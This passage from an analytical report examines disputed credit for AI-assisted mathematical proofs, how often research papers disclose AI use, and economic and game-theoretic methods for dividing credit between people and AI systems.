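### Buckmaster and Alpöge's year

The other group was Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof. Buckmaster describes their work as a private collaboration in which neither employer had an official role. They began working with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method about a year before OpenAI's announcement and used several language models throughout, mainly Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

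For most of the year they made slow progress, working through the literature and strengthening earlier results. On August 15 they obtained a breakdown of the Euler equations with a smooth force, and a week later they had checked it in Lean. Buckmaster called the first model-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". The two then worked on understanding the proof and rewriting it so that a colleague could follow it.

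In this case, people chose the method and models apparently did much of the work of carrying it out. Buckmaster gave the dates, named the models and credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea, but he did not say which of the later ideas came from him, from Alpöge or from a model. He may not have known, since working out who contributed what over a year of conversation is no easier with a model than with a colleague.

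### What OpenAI told them

OpenAI contacted the pair on September 6, after its Lean check finished. The company says it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes and wanted to recognize their priority in a joint announcement. Buckmaster spoke with Bubeck and another OpenAI mathematician that afternoon. The two sides disagree about much of what happened, and TNW notes that no independent party has tested either account.

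The accounts disagree first about how much people had done. Bubeck's first text to Alpöge described a proof that an internal model had produced "with very little human input", and Bubeck has confirmed that the message is real. Buckmaster says OpenAI showed him a prompt and told him that the model had simply been given the problem statement. He says he learned during the call that a whole team had been involved, had tried easier problems first, and had used Codex to write the prompt he had seen. He concluded that Bubeck's description was untrue.

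OpenAI's public account, published two days later, is closer to what Buckmaster says he learned during the call than to the text message. Bubeck may have meant that people supplied very little mathematics, and the phrase is defensible in that sense. But someone who had read only the text would have imagined one prompt and one answer, not people moving thousands of agents from one problem to another. This is a good reason to distrust even honest short descriptions of human input.

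They also disagree about where the direction came from. Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else trying to use a smooth force, and he did not believe anyone would arrive at this route within days by giving a model the problem statement. He wrote that hearing the word "forced" was "a bright red flag". Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced OpenAI's in any way, and OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of that work before its release.

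OpenAI's account contains a possible innocent explanation. Versions C and D of the official problem allow a smooth outside force, and the staff gave those versions to some of the groups. An agent told to use a force to make solutions break down would have good reason to look for earlier attempts, and would find Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. Buckmaster says he heard on the call that work had started on the *unforced* problem, which fits this explanation less well, although he may have been hearing about the Euler effort. The prompts and their timestamps would probably settle this.

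Altman wrote that the two groups' approaches "appear to be different", while Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because two proofs can share the strategy of using a smooth force and still differ in almost every line. Buckmaster and Alpöge had shown that solutions of the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. OpenAI's agents showed that Euler solutions can break down without any force, and then that Navier–Stokes solutions can break down under a smooth one.

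Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. Bubeck says he never asked for this for the pair's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and that he remarked it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. Buckmaster also says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked him, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck says he was asking why anyone would take such a risk over unfounded accusations. He has apologized for an "extremely poor choice of words" and says he took the remark back immediately. Altman wrote that Bubeck and the rest of the team had behaved with integrity.

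OpenAI says that in these discussions it offered to show the pair all of its prompts and, later, the proof. Bubeck's text to Alpöge also offered to share everything. Buckmaster wrote afterwards that he had not seen the proof and did not know what the model had done. The offer counts in OpenAI's favor, since a company with something to hide in its prompts probably wouldn't make it. But OpenAI made the offer privately to two people in the middle of a quarrel, and other readers still have only the company's description.

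### Could the drafts have reached the model?

Buckmaster says he and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on these sessions and says he did not get an answer. He also says that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data and that he isn't accusing anyone.

The drafts could have had an effect in two ways. The first is that somebody, or some agent, looked them up. OpenAI denies this, and its researcher Noam Brown wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security clusters without live access to the web. The second is that the drafts entered the model's training data. Here OpenAI was less definite. It called this unlikely but said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. ("De-identified"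 means that the company has removed the details that connect a text to a person. An idea for a proof could survive that process.)

Whether this was possible depends partly on the type of account. Mills reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. Live Science could not establish which type Buckmaster had. The timing leaves only a little room for it, since the pair had their Euler breakthrough on August 15 and OpenAI says the new model's training began on August 28.

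The theorems are some evidence against simple copying. The agents proved that the Euler equations break down with no force and then solved the full Navier–Stokes problem, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had done neither. Drafts that the agents partly remembered might have led them to a promising idea but could not have supplied the whole proof.

This possibility makes the uplift harder to interpret. Anyone could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, but not the drafts in someone else's Codex sessions. If the drafts did help, part of what the model added was two other people's unpublished thinking. An uplift estimate would still count this, because it is a real difference between having the system and not having it. But the estimate would poorly predict how the same model would do on a problem where no expert had been typing in drafts for a year.

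The dispute has also affected what people publish. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their Euler paper in September before they were happy with it, and Buckmaster said it could "only be described as AI slop". On November 20 they posted a 79-page paper on a breakdown of Navier–Stokes with no outside force. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that "after last time, we couldn't risk waiting", so the write-up was unpolished and models had helped with much of it. The Lean proof is about 600,000 lines long and depends on a numerical calculation that the two had not yet released on November 21. Researchers in such a hurry are unlikely to write down who thought of what.

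Live Science quotes Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, as saying that even a rumor can now set off a huge AI effort to finish a problem before the original researchers do. He worries that mathematicians may respond by no longer sharing promising directions. That would make uplift harder to estimate, because outsiders would know less about how close people already were to a proof.

### "Believe in yourself"

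In the most fully documented case, the person directing the AI system was not a mathematician. The case concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the Riemann zeta function. The places where this function equals zero, called its zeros, describe how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for this lie on a single line. Mathematicians had not proved this, but they had proved that at least some share of these zeros lie on the line, and over many decades they had raised that share to 41.6%. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

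Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas of its own, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. Over the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, copies of itself with separate tasks, which ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of scripts and reviewed one another's work. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but one of them came across the route to the new bound. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, less than a four-thousandth of the number OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes.

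Anthropic describes Sumner's input as "mostly limited" to encouragement, such as "keep going" or "believe in yourself". This provided almost no mathematical steering, but encouragement can matter a lot when the alternative is stopping. Claude had been skeptical that it could make progress, and after 650 failures a less stubborn person might well have given up without a result.

Sumner also asked at least one question that changed the theorem. Claude by then had an argument that half of the zeros lie on the line, which would have been a record, and Sumner asked whether the figure could go higher. Claude identified two ways to improve the argument, and a new subagent found the inequality that raised the bound to two thirds. The question contained no number theory, and Claude might have asked it anyway. Rerunning the session from that point without the question would be a better way to find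 out how much the human added than debating whether Sumner understood the answer.

Other people contributed after the discovery. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, both mathematicians at Anthropic, studied the argument, checked it and related it to earlier work. Eric Easley worked with Claude on a Lean version. Anthropic also asked two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, to look at the paper.

Humans contributed much more before the session. Claude combined a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with recent work by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh. Their papers had made it possible to use certain techniques from 1973 without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic says the result "draws heavily" on this research. All of it was public, so a human expert could in principle have combined the same results. Someone might have done so within the year, or the combination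 might have been so unexpected that nobody would have tried it.

Anthropic also lists detailed transcripts of Claude's work alongside the paper, so its account can be tested in a way that OpenAI's can't. But Anthropic doesn't say how many similar sessions led nowhere. The result would be strong evidence of what a non-mathematician can achieve with Claude if Sumner was the only person at the company to try this, but much weaker evidence if two hundred colleagues had also told Claude to believe in itself and got nothing.

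### A proof without a paper

The zeta-zeros record lasted about three months. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to Maier (2026), *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, he published a four-page note and a body of Lean code. Torres reports that Alpöge said he published no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

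Other people checked the code quickly and thoroughly. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and ran a second, independently written checker on the nearly 1.5 million declarations on which the theorems depend. The checker found no errors. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement published the day after the release, certified both the proof and the formal statement and expressed "full confidence" in the result.

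They had no comparable evidence about how Alpöge and Claude found it. The best description comes from Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta, whose reporting Torres summarizes. Kakaes described months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. This suggests much more mathematical steering than in the other two cases, since Alpöge is a serious number theorist and Sumner isn't a mathematician. But "expert guidance" could mean that Alpöge supplied the central idea and left Claude to fill in the details, that he told Claude which existing theories to combine, or that he did little more than recognize which of Claude's attempts were worth continuing.

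It is also hard to tell from the proof itself who contributed what, because people are still trying to understand it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with the help of Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini. The second version, two days after the release, was 265 pages long and reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, none of which the guide proves outright. A finished guide would explain why the theorem is true, which would be very valuable to mathematicians, but it would not show whether Alpöge or Claude first thought of the main construction.

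By coincidence, a small piece of evidence about what people can do without AI appeared the same day. Torres reports that Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge's release also covered. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI, and Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people, with help from AI models, had reported problems in it. Estimates of the uplift from the AI-assisted proof depend on whether the problems in this unrelated draft can be repaired. If they can, people might have had a proof without AI not long after the AI-assisted one, and the uplift would mostly be getting the proof sooner. If they can't, the uplift could be many decades.

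### Missing predecessors and single prompts

The earlier human work is easy to see in the Navier–Stokes and zeta-zeros cases because the companies and journalists named it. It is harder to see in the case of OpenAI's October 2026 proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted the proof but found that the human work it rests on had not received proper credit. This is unfair to the people who did that work, and readers who don't know how far they had got will overestimate the AI system's uplift.

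OpenAI's unit-distance paper of May 2026 carried only the company's name, not the names of the people who took part in the work. A blogger later named those who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Others can now ask them what they did, but the names alone don't reveal how many attempts they made or what they changed between attempts.

Torres, again summarizing Kakaes, contrasts Alpöge's months of guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Using a single prompt rules out hints partway through, but someone still picks the problems, writes the prompt and decides which answers to publish. Readers also can't tell from the proofs how many problems were tried. If a company released 377 proofs after trying 400 problems, its model would be extraordinarily reliable. If it had tried 40,000, the same proofs would show that the model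 sometimes succeeds and that a person or program is good at finding the successes.

### What the accounts disclose

The table compares the three accounts discussed at greatest length above. The Riemann column is based on Torres's summary of the release and the early coverage, so "not reported" in that column means that Torres does not mention the item.

| | Navier–Stokes (OpenAI, September 2026) | Zeta zeros (Anthropic, August 2026) | Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, November 2026) |
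|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Described but not published; OpenAI says it offered to show them to Buckmaster and Alpöge | Some quoted; Anthropic lists detailed transcripts | Not reported |
| Steering | Seven main choices described, mostly without times | Choice of problem, a second attempt after the first failed, and encouragement | Months of expert guidance, with no breakdown |
| Compute | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion output tokens | Two sessions, about 60 subagents in the second, and 31 million output tokens | Not reported |
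| Failed attempts | Totals for all problems, but no description of the failures | 650 failed ideas in the first session; number of other staff attempts not given | Not reported |
| Prior information | A rumor, a cached copy of the internet and the agents' own Euler solution; the proof cites earlier research | Names the main papers that Claude combined; Claude also downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new | Draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to one number theorist |
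| Possible influence of training data | OpenAI calls help from the pair's de-identified data unlikely but cannot rule it out | Not discussed, apart from a suggestion that training had made Claude skeptical | Not reported |

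## How much AI use in research goes unreported, and why?

OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their best-known proofs because the proofs were news. An ordinary paper usually includes a sentence or two about how AI was used, or nothing. Several researchers have counted these statements, and others have used the wording of papers to estimate how many are missing.

### What authors report

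Most mathematicians post their papers on arXiv, a public website, before a journal has reviewed them. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) tracked these preprints for the research group Epoch AI and found that the share acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research in 6% of the August preprints. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine.

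A sixfold rise in acknowledgments of AI use in four months could mean that many more mathematicians had started using AI, since stronger models came out that summer, or that those who already used it had started to admit it. Probably both happened, and a count of acknowledgments can't separate them.

Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, did a smaller count by hand. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), he opened all 152 new arXiv submissions in classical analysis and representation theory from September 14 to 18. He found no statement about AI in 85 of them. Another 53 reported using AI for the mathematics, and 8 reported using it only for things like language, typesetting or figures. The remaining 6 stated that no AI had been used.

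If these statements are honest, between 61 (53 plus 8) and 146 of the papers involved AI, or 40% to 96%. The upper limit assumes that all 85 papers without a statement involved it too. For mathematical use alone, the range is 53 to 138 papers, or 35% to 91%.

Reading more papers would not narrow the gap between these limits, which comes from authors who said nothing about AI use. Narrowing it requires finding out what those authors did. De Bie emailed every paper's authors and had 33 replies when he published his results. Several authors promised to add a statement in their next revision.

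Of the 67 papers with a statement about AI use, 61 (91%) involved AI. The share is probably lower among papers without a statement, because people who used no AI have little reason to say so, and De Bie found that they sometimes need convincing to do it. De Bie still thinks that mathematical use is more common than the reported third.

His 35% is also much higher than Abrishami's 6%. Fields and dates may explain some of the difference, but the definitions matter too. De Bie counted any use of AI for the mathematics, which can include checking a proof the author had already written. Abrishami's figure covers only contributions the authors described as substantial, so it is closer to what uplift researchers want to know.

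In *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, Abrishami (2026) found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledged using specialized AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

Some computer scientists disclose AI use even more often, though mostly for minor uses. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and in 40% of 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the text and 16% mentioned writing or editing code.

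Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists which uses of AI authors ought to disclose. They thought using AI for editing rarely needed disclosure, but using it to propose a hypothesis usually did. They also wanted disclosure more when the human had done less of the work. So authors mostly disclose the uses that readers care least about. Perhaps few authors used AI for anything more important, or perhaps those who did were less willing to disclose it.

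Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement about language model use, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions that had no authors in common. According to the statement, the model played no part in the ideas, the methods or the design of the experiments. That may have been true of all 95 papers, but at most one group of authors can have written it to describe their own work. A commercial detector classified the statement as AI-generated.

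### Estimating AI use from the text

Language models overuse certain words, so researchers can look for undisclosed AI writing by counting those words. Serat (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, did this for 207,111 astronomy papers from 2015 to mid-2026. Serat measured how often the words appear in unassisted writing, using papers from before 2020, and in assisted writing, using 392 papers whose authors disclosed using a model. Serat then estimated what mixture of the two would produce the counts in recent papers, and found that more than half showed signs of language-model use. Authors disclosed AI use in only 0.81% of the papers from 2025, or one paper for every 66 that showed signs of it.

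The estimate depends on how often these words would appear today if nobody used a language model. Serat points out that nobody has been able to observe that frequency since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and therefore projected the earlier frequency forward under three assumptions and reported all three results. In the blog post *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, telescoper (2026), a journal editor, recommends Serat's paper but objects that scientific language was changing long before AI. The editor would like to see the same method applied to 2006–2010 and 2011–2015. This would be a good check, because any apparent rise in AI writing in those years would have to be an error.

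The 392 disclosed papers may also be unrepresentative. If authors who disclose AI use rely on it more heavily than those who use it without disclosing, undisclosed papers carry fainter traces than assumed in the model, and Serat's estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if authors who disclose are the lighter users.

Estimates for other fields vary with the date and the method. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, used word frequencies in 1.1 million papers up to September 2024 to put AI-modified writing at up to 22% in computer science and up to 9% in mathematics. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) Library reports that in a manual check of 200 of the computer science papers, only 1% disclosed any AI use. In biomedicine, about 14% of the 1.5 million abstracts indexed in 2024 contained words that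 suggest AI use, according to a *Nature* figure cited by He and Bu (2025) in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*.

AI-written text also appears to have spread quickly in economics papers. In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) ran economics papers through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram classified at least one 300-word passage as AI-written in almost half of the arXiv papers and roughly a quarter of the National Bureau of Economic Research working papers. It flagged almost no papers from 2022, so false positives probably explain little of the increase.

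Readers can correct a detector's raw figure if they know how often it makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-written papers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written papers that it leaves alone. The papers it flags are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

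true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 40% of papers. The true share of AI-written papers is then 0.35 / 0.75, or about 47%. In a sample of 1,000 papers, that would be 467 AI-written papers. The detector would correctly flag about 373 of them and wrongly flag about 27 of the other 533, for a total of 400, which matches the 40% flagged.

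The company unslop (2026) ran its AI detector on 12,750 arXiv papers and flagged about a third of the new ones. It reports that the detector has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99.6%, and correcting for the errors these figures imply raises the share to about 39%. The same paper could score under 20% on its abstract and over 70% on its main text, so studies that use only abstracts may miss a good deal of AI use.

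Sensitivity also falls as authors learn which words suggest AI use. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and several other words became much rarer in arXiv abstracts soon after people identified them as ChatGPT favorites in early 2024, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept becoming more common. In astronomy, Serat found that the excess of marker words per assisted paper more than halved between 2023 and 2026. If the sensitivity in the example above had dropped from 80% to 60%, a 40% flag rate would imply a true share of 64%, but anyone still assuming 80% would report 47%.

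All of these methods detect AI-written text, which is a poor indicator of whether AI contributed ideas. They would miss a mathematician who gets the decisive idea from a chatbot and writes up the proof herself, and may well flag one who proves a theorem alone and asks a chatbot to fix the English. As He and Bu acknowledge, their method can't distinguish polishing from substantial writing by AI.

Many of the 66 papers in Serat's ratio of 66 to 1 may have used AI only for language editing, which, as De Bie notes, authors often don't have to mention. The ratio shows that disclosure statements are a bad way to count AI users, but not that 65 groups of astronomers hid something important about their research.

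### Do rules make authors disclose?

He and Bu collected the AI policies of 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had one in January 2025, nearly always requiring disclosure. They then estimated the amount of AI writing in 5.2 million papers and found that it grew at about the same pace in journals with and without a policy. Most of the policies allow authors to use AI as long as they disclose it, so this growth is only weak evidence that the policies failed.

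He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. Two-thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of all journals had one. This is roughly what we would expect if the policies had made no difference, assuming that about 70% of the searched papers were also in journals with a policy.

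There are some reasons not to give up on disclosure rules yet. He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, and some of the papers were probably written before then. They looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgments, so they would have missed any made in a cover letter or submission form, where a few journals ask for them. The disclosure rate also rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, though they estimated that even then 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

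The table shows how far disclosure rates differ between groups of papers.

| Papers | Source | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles since 2023 | He and Bu | 0.1% |
| Astronomy papers, 2025 | Serat | 0.81% |
| Biology preprints, reported in October 2026 | Abrishami | 17% |
| Mathematics preprints, August 2026 | Abrishami | 25% |
| Preprints in two areas of mathematics, September 2026 | De Bie | 40% |
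| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | Mohapatra and Pruthi | 40% |
| Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | Mohapatra and Pruthi | 64% |

Computer scientists may be more relaxed about AI, and the journal articles are older than most of the other papers. How a venue asks for disclosure probably matters too. ICLR encouraged authors to put their statement in a separate section of the paper, while EMNLP let them use either the main text or a checklist. A separate section is hard to overlook, but that may also be why 95 groups of authors filled it with the same text.

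Disclosure rules can also fail for lack of enforcement. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms that required authors to disclose AI use. He considered at least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to him low-quality and heavily AI-generated. Half of those were obvious, but the others took more work to identify. One received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and missed that the later proofs had no substance. Authors who broke the disclosure rule were rarely punished. Few of those who tried to follow it gave enough detail to be useful, which Kretschmer blames on the policy's vague wording.

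A better test may soon be possible. The publisher Springer told the editorial board of De Bie's journal that it would require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. Researchers will know the starting date, which He and Bu did not, and could compare Springer's mathematics journals with those of publishers that did not change their policies. They could then see whether more authors make statements, but they would need another way to check whether the statements are true.

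### Why authors stay quiet

*The Disclosure Tax*, an essay on Washington University in St. Louis' mathematics site, describes colleagues who use AI daily and recommend it to others but hesitate to mention it in a paper. They worry that readers will take "AI helped us carry this out" to mean "AI had the idea". They aren't worried that readers will think the proof is wrong, since readers can check it. Nobody rewards them for disclosing AI use, and a skeptical referee might punish them for it.

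The essay treats this as a coordination problem. If every author disclosed AI use, disclosure would be as unremarkable as naming the software used, and it would have no downside. While few do, the first to disclose face most of the downside, so each author prefers to let someone else go first. Each disclosure reduces the downside for the next author, which would help explain why acknowledgments of AI in mathematics rose so fast in 2026. However, the strength of the new models may be enough to explain the rise.

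People discuss the penalty for disclosing AI use more confidently than the direct evidence supports. The headline of Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) attributes the 0.1% disclosure rate to fear of stigma. He and Bu suggest that authors may fear harsher reviews or damage to their reputation, and that some don't know the rules or can't tell how much use requires a statement. But they counted statements and did not ask authors for their reasons.

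Mohapatra and Pruthi summarize an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which people rated research abstracts labeled with different amounts of AI involvement. Abstracts written by a person and edited by a model scored highest for clarity, and those written entirely by a model scored lowest for quality and trust. Without a label, readers speculated about where the text came from, and adding one made them more trusting. Disclosure may therefore help authors who used AI lightly and hurt those who used it heavily. If authors expect this, they will tend to omit the disclosures that matter most for measuring uplift. But the experiment tested ratings of abstracts, and a hiring committee judging a theorem may react differently.

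Some authors may not be afraid to disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi also cite a survey of 777 researchers, which suggests that people leave out AI use because they have decided it was appropriate or because it has come to seem normal. A mathematician who asks a model twenty questions a day may not think to list them, just as she wouldn't list her web searches. Others disclose selectively. De Bie came across authors who said they had used AI but explicitly refused to name the model, so readers can't tell whether they had a free chatbot or the strongest system on the market.

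Fear of losing credit can change how researchers use AI, as well as whether they report it. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* warns that mathematicians may keep their most promising ideas away from AI because they expect to get less credit if a model makes the decisive contribution. It raises this concern especially for early-career researchers, whose prospects can depend on a few results. If many researchers did this, papers written without AI would start from better ideas, and comparing them with AI-assisted papers would make AI look less useful than it is.

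### Why companies have the opposite incentive

A company that sells a language model gets better advertising from a famous theorem if the model seems to have proved it with little human help. Sébastien Bubeck may have been sincere about the "very little human input" behind the Navier–Stokes proof, but he also had a commercial reason to see it that way. An author worried about credit would have had a reason to see the human input as larger.

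The planned Caltech contest gives some idea of what companies will pay to be associated with such results. Quanta Magazine reports that the students asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting an offer of perhaps $50,000. Anthropic agreed to the full amount and OpenAI pledged the same, though both withdrew after the protests. These were large sums for 40 hours of undergraduate mathematics, but the companies may also have wanted to support students, and the credits probably cost them less than face value.

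Companies can exaggerate the AI's part without saying anything false. They can announce the problems their model solved and leave out the ones it didn't, or describe the model's work in detail and the staff's work in a sentence. They can also cite too little earlier research, which inflates the apparent uplift, as in the Yang–Mills case. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a public project in which mathematicians are revising OpenAI's October write-ups, partly because the citations were incomplete.

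A company might even gain from hiding its AI system at first. Kretschmer suspects that some of the AI-generated papers at SODA came from companies hoping to show that their models could outperform people. One group admitted in its reply to the reviewers that language models had generated its whole submission and that nobody in the group had read it. The group was testing whether such papers could get past human referees and planned to use the reviews to train its paper-writing model. If the reviewers had been fooled, the group could have announced a success that depended on hiding the AI's role.

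Commercial interests don't always prevent disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered much of what outsiders know about how their proofs were produced. Both companies are also helping to pay for a $15 million Simons Foundation program that will fund, among other things, workshops on standards for evaluating AI in mathematics. Torres points out that the companies are therefore co-funding the standards meant to govern their own tools. Mathematicians may get better standards than they could have afforded alone, but they should check whether those standards require companies to report failed attempts and human steering.

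Authors who hide their AI use lower estimates of uplift, and companies that play down human help raise them. We can't assume these errors cancel out, because the first affects thousands of ordinary papers, the second affects a small number of famous ones, and nobody knows the size of either. Someone who compared OpenAI's announced theorems with a year of ordinary preprints would make both errors and could not tell whether the resulting estimate was too high or too low.

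## Can a finished result be divided into human and AI shares?

Even an honest author may be unable to say what share of a theorem came from an AI system. Better records would help, but when a person and an AI system achieve much more together than separately, there may be no correct division to report.

### An example with three success rates

Suppose, as in the imagined experiment with 200 experts, that a mathematician solves 10% of hard problems alone and 80% with an AI system, an uplift of 70 percentage points. If the AI system solves 20% alone, adding the mathematician raises the success rate by 60 points. Crediting each with the increase from adding them would assign 130 points in total, but together they solve only 80% of the problems.

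The total is too high because 50 of the 80 points (80 − 10 − 20) appear only when both are present, and we have counted those 50 twice.

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way around this in 1953. The Shapley value gives each contributor the average of what it adds over all orders in which contributors could join. Here there are two orders:

- If the mathematician comes first, she adds 10 and the AI system then adds 70.
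- If the AI system comes first, it adds 20 and the mathematician then adds 60.

The AI system's value is (70 + 20) / 2 = 45 and the mathematician's is (10 + 60) / 2 = 35, which add up to 80.

For any number of contributors n, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out contributor i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is what the group achieves by itself. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S join before i if all orders are equally likely. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, list the four axioms that single out this rule. The contributors together receive the whole value. Someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and two contributors who always add the same amount get the same credit. Finally, the credit for two results combined is the sum of the credits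 for each.

With two contributors, the Shapley value gives each its solo success rate plus half of the 50 points they produce only together. The axioms require this even split however the proof was produced.

The calculation also needs four success rates: with both contributors, with each alone, and with neither (taken here as zero). A published proof shows only that the rate with both is above zero. Suppose the mathematician could have solved 75% of the problems alone and the AI system 5%, while the pair still solved 80%. The Shapley values would then be 75 for the mathematician and 5 for the AI system, but the published proof might be identical.

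Researchers can estimate Shapley values when they can run a process many times. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) does this for a software agent's actions by sampling what would have happened if some of them had been different. A finished proof is the outcome of one run, which is not enough for this kind of estimate.

The answer also depends on who counts as a contributor. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) lists the company that trained the model separately from the people who chose the problems, built the software around the model and ran it. Suppose we split the AI system in our example into a model and the surrounding software, each useless without the other. The mathematician, the company that trained the model and the people who wrote the software would then each have a Shapley value of about 27. The mathematician's value was 35 before the split, though her work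 and all the success rates are unchanged.

### Team production

Economists studied the same problem in firms. In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz discussed workers who lift heavy cargo into trucks together. An employer who sees only how much cargo they load can't tell how much each worker added. Alchian and Demsetz argued that finding out may cost so much that firms reward effort instead. *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, a reply to them, distinguishes contributions that are hard to measure in practice from contributions that are impossible to measure because the workers produce something extra as a team. Our example has both problems. Measuring the 10% and the 20% would take many trials, and even perfect measurements would not settle who should get the other 50 points.

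Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied how this affects people's incentives. In the basic setting, as described in Border's (2004) lecture notes on the article, team members see the total output but not one another's effort. Suppose two coauthors split the credit for a paper equally, and one of them could make it 10 units better with 7 units of effort. She would get only 5 of the 10, so she doesn't do the work, although it is worth doing.

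Paying each member the full value of what they add would fix this, but the payments could exceed what the team produced, as 130 exceeds 80. Holmstrom concluded that someone outside the team should run an incentive scheme whose payments don't have to match the output. A mathematics department does something similar if it counts a joint paper in full for every coauthor. This may be a sensible way to motivate people, but the resulting credits aren't shares of the work.

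### But-for causes and degrees of responsibility

Lawyers often ask whether an outcome would have happened but for some action. In our example, the pair solves 80 of 100 problems. Alone, the AI system would have solved at most 20 of those 80, and the mathematician at most 10. So at least 50 of the 80 proofs required both of them. For each of those proofs, the mathematician and the AI system are both but-for causes of the whole proof, so the test can't divide it into shares.

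The but-for test fails in the opposite direction when there are more contributors than the result needs. In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) describe three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. A leave-one-out rule credits each contributor with the drop in the outcome if only that contributor were absent, so it gives all three walkers zero credit. It would also give zero credit to two AI systems that each supplied a mathematician with the same lemma.

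Braham and van Hees instead ask whether an action was a necessary part of some set of actions that was sufficient for the outcome. Any two walkers are sufficient, and each is necessary to the pair, so all three count as causes. Braham and van Hees measure each person's degree of causation by counting the cases in which that person's action was necessary in this sense, much as political scientists measure voting power.

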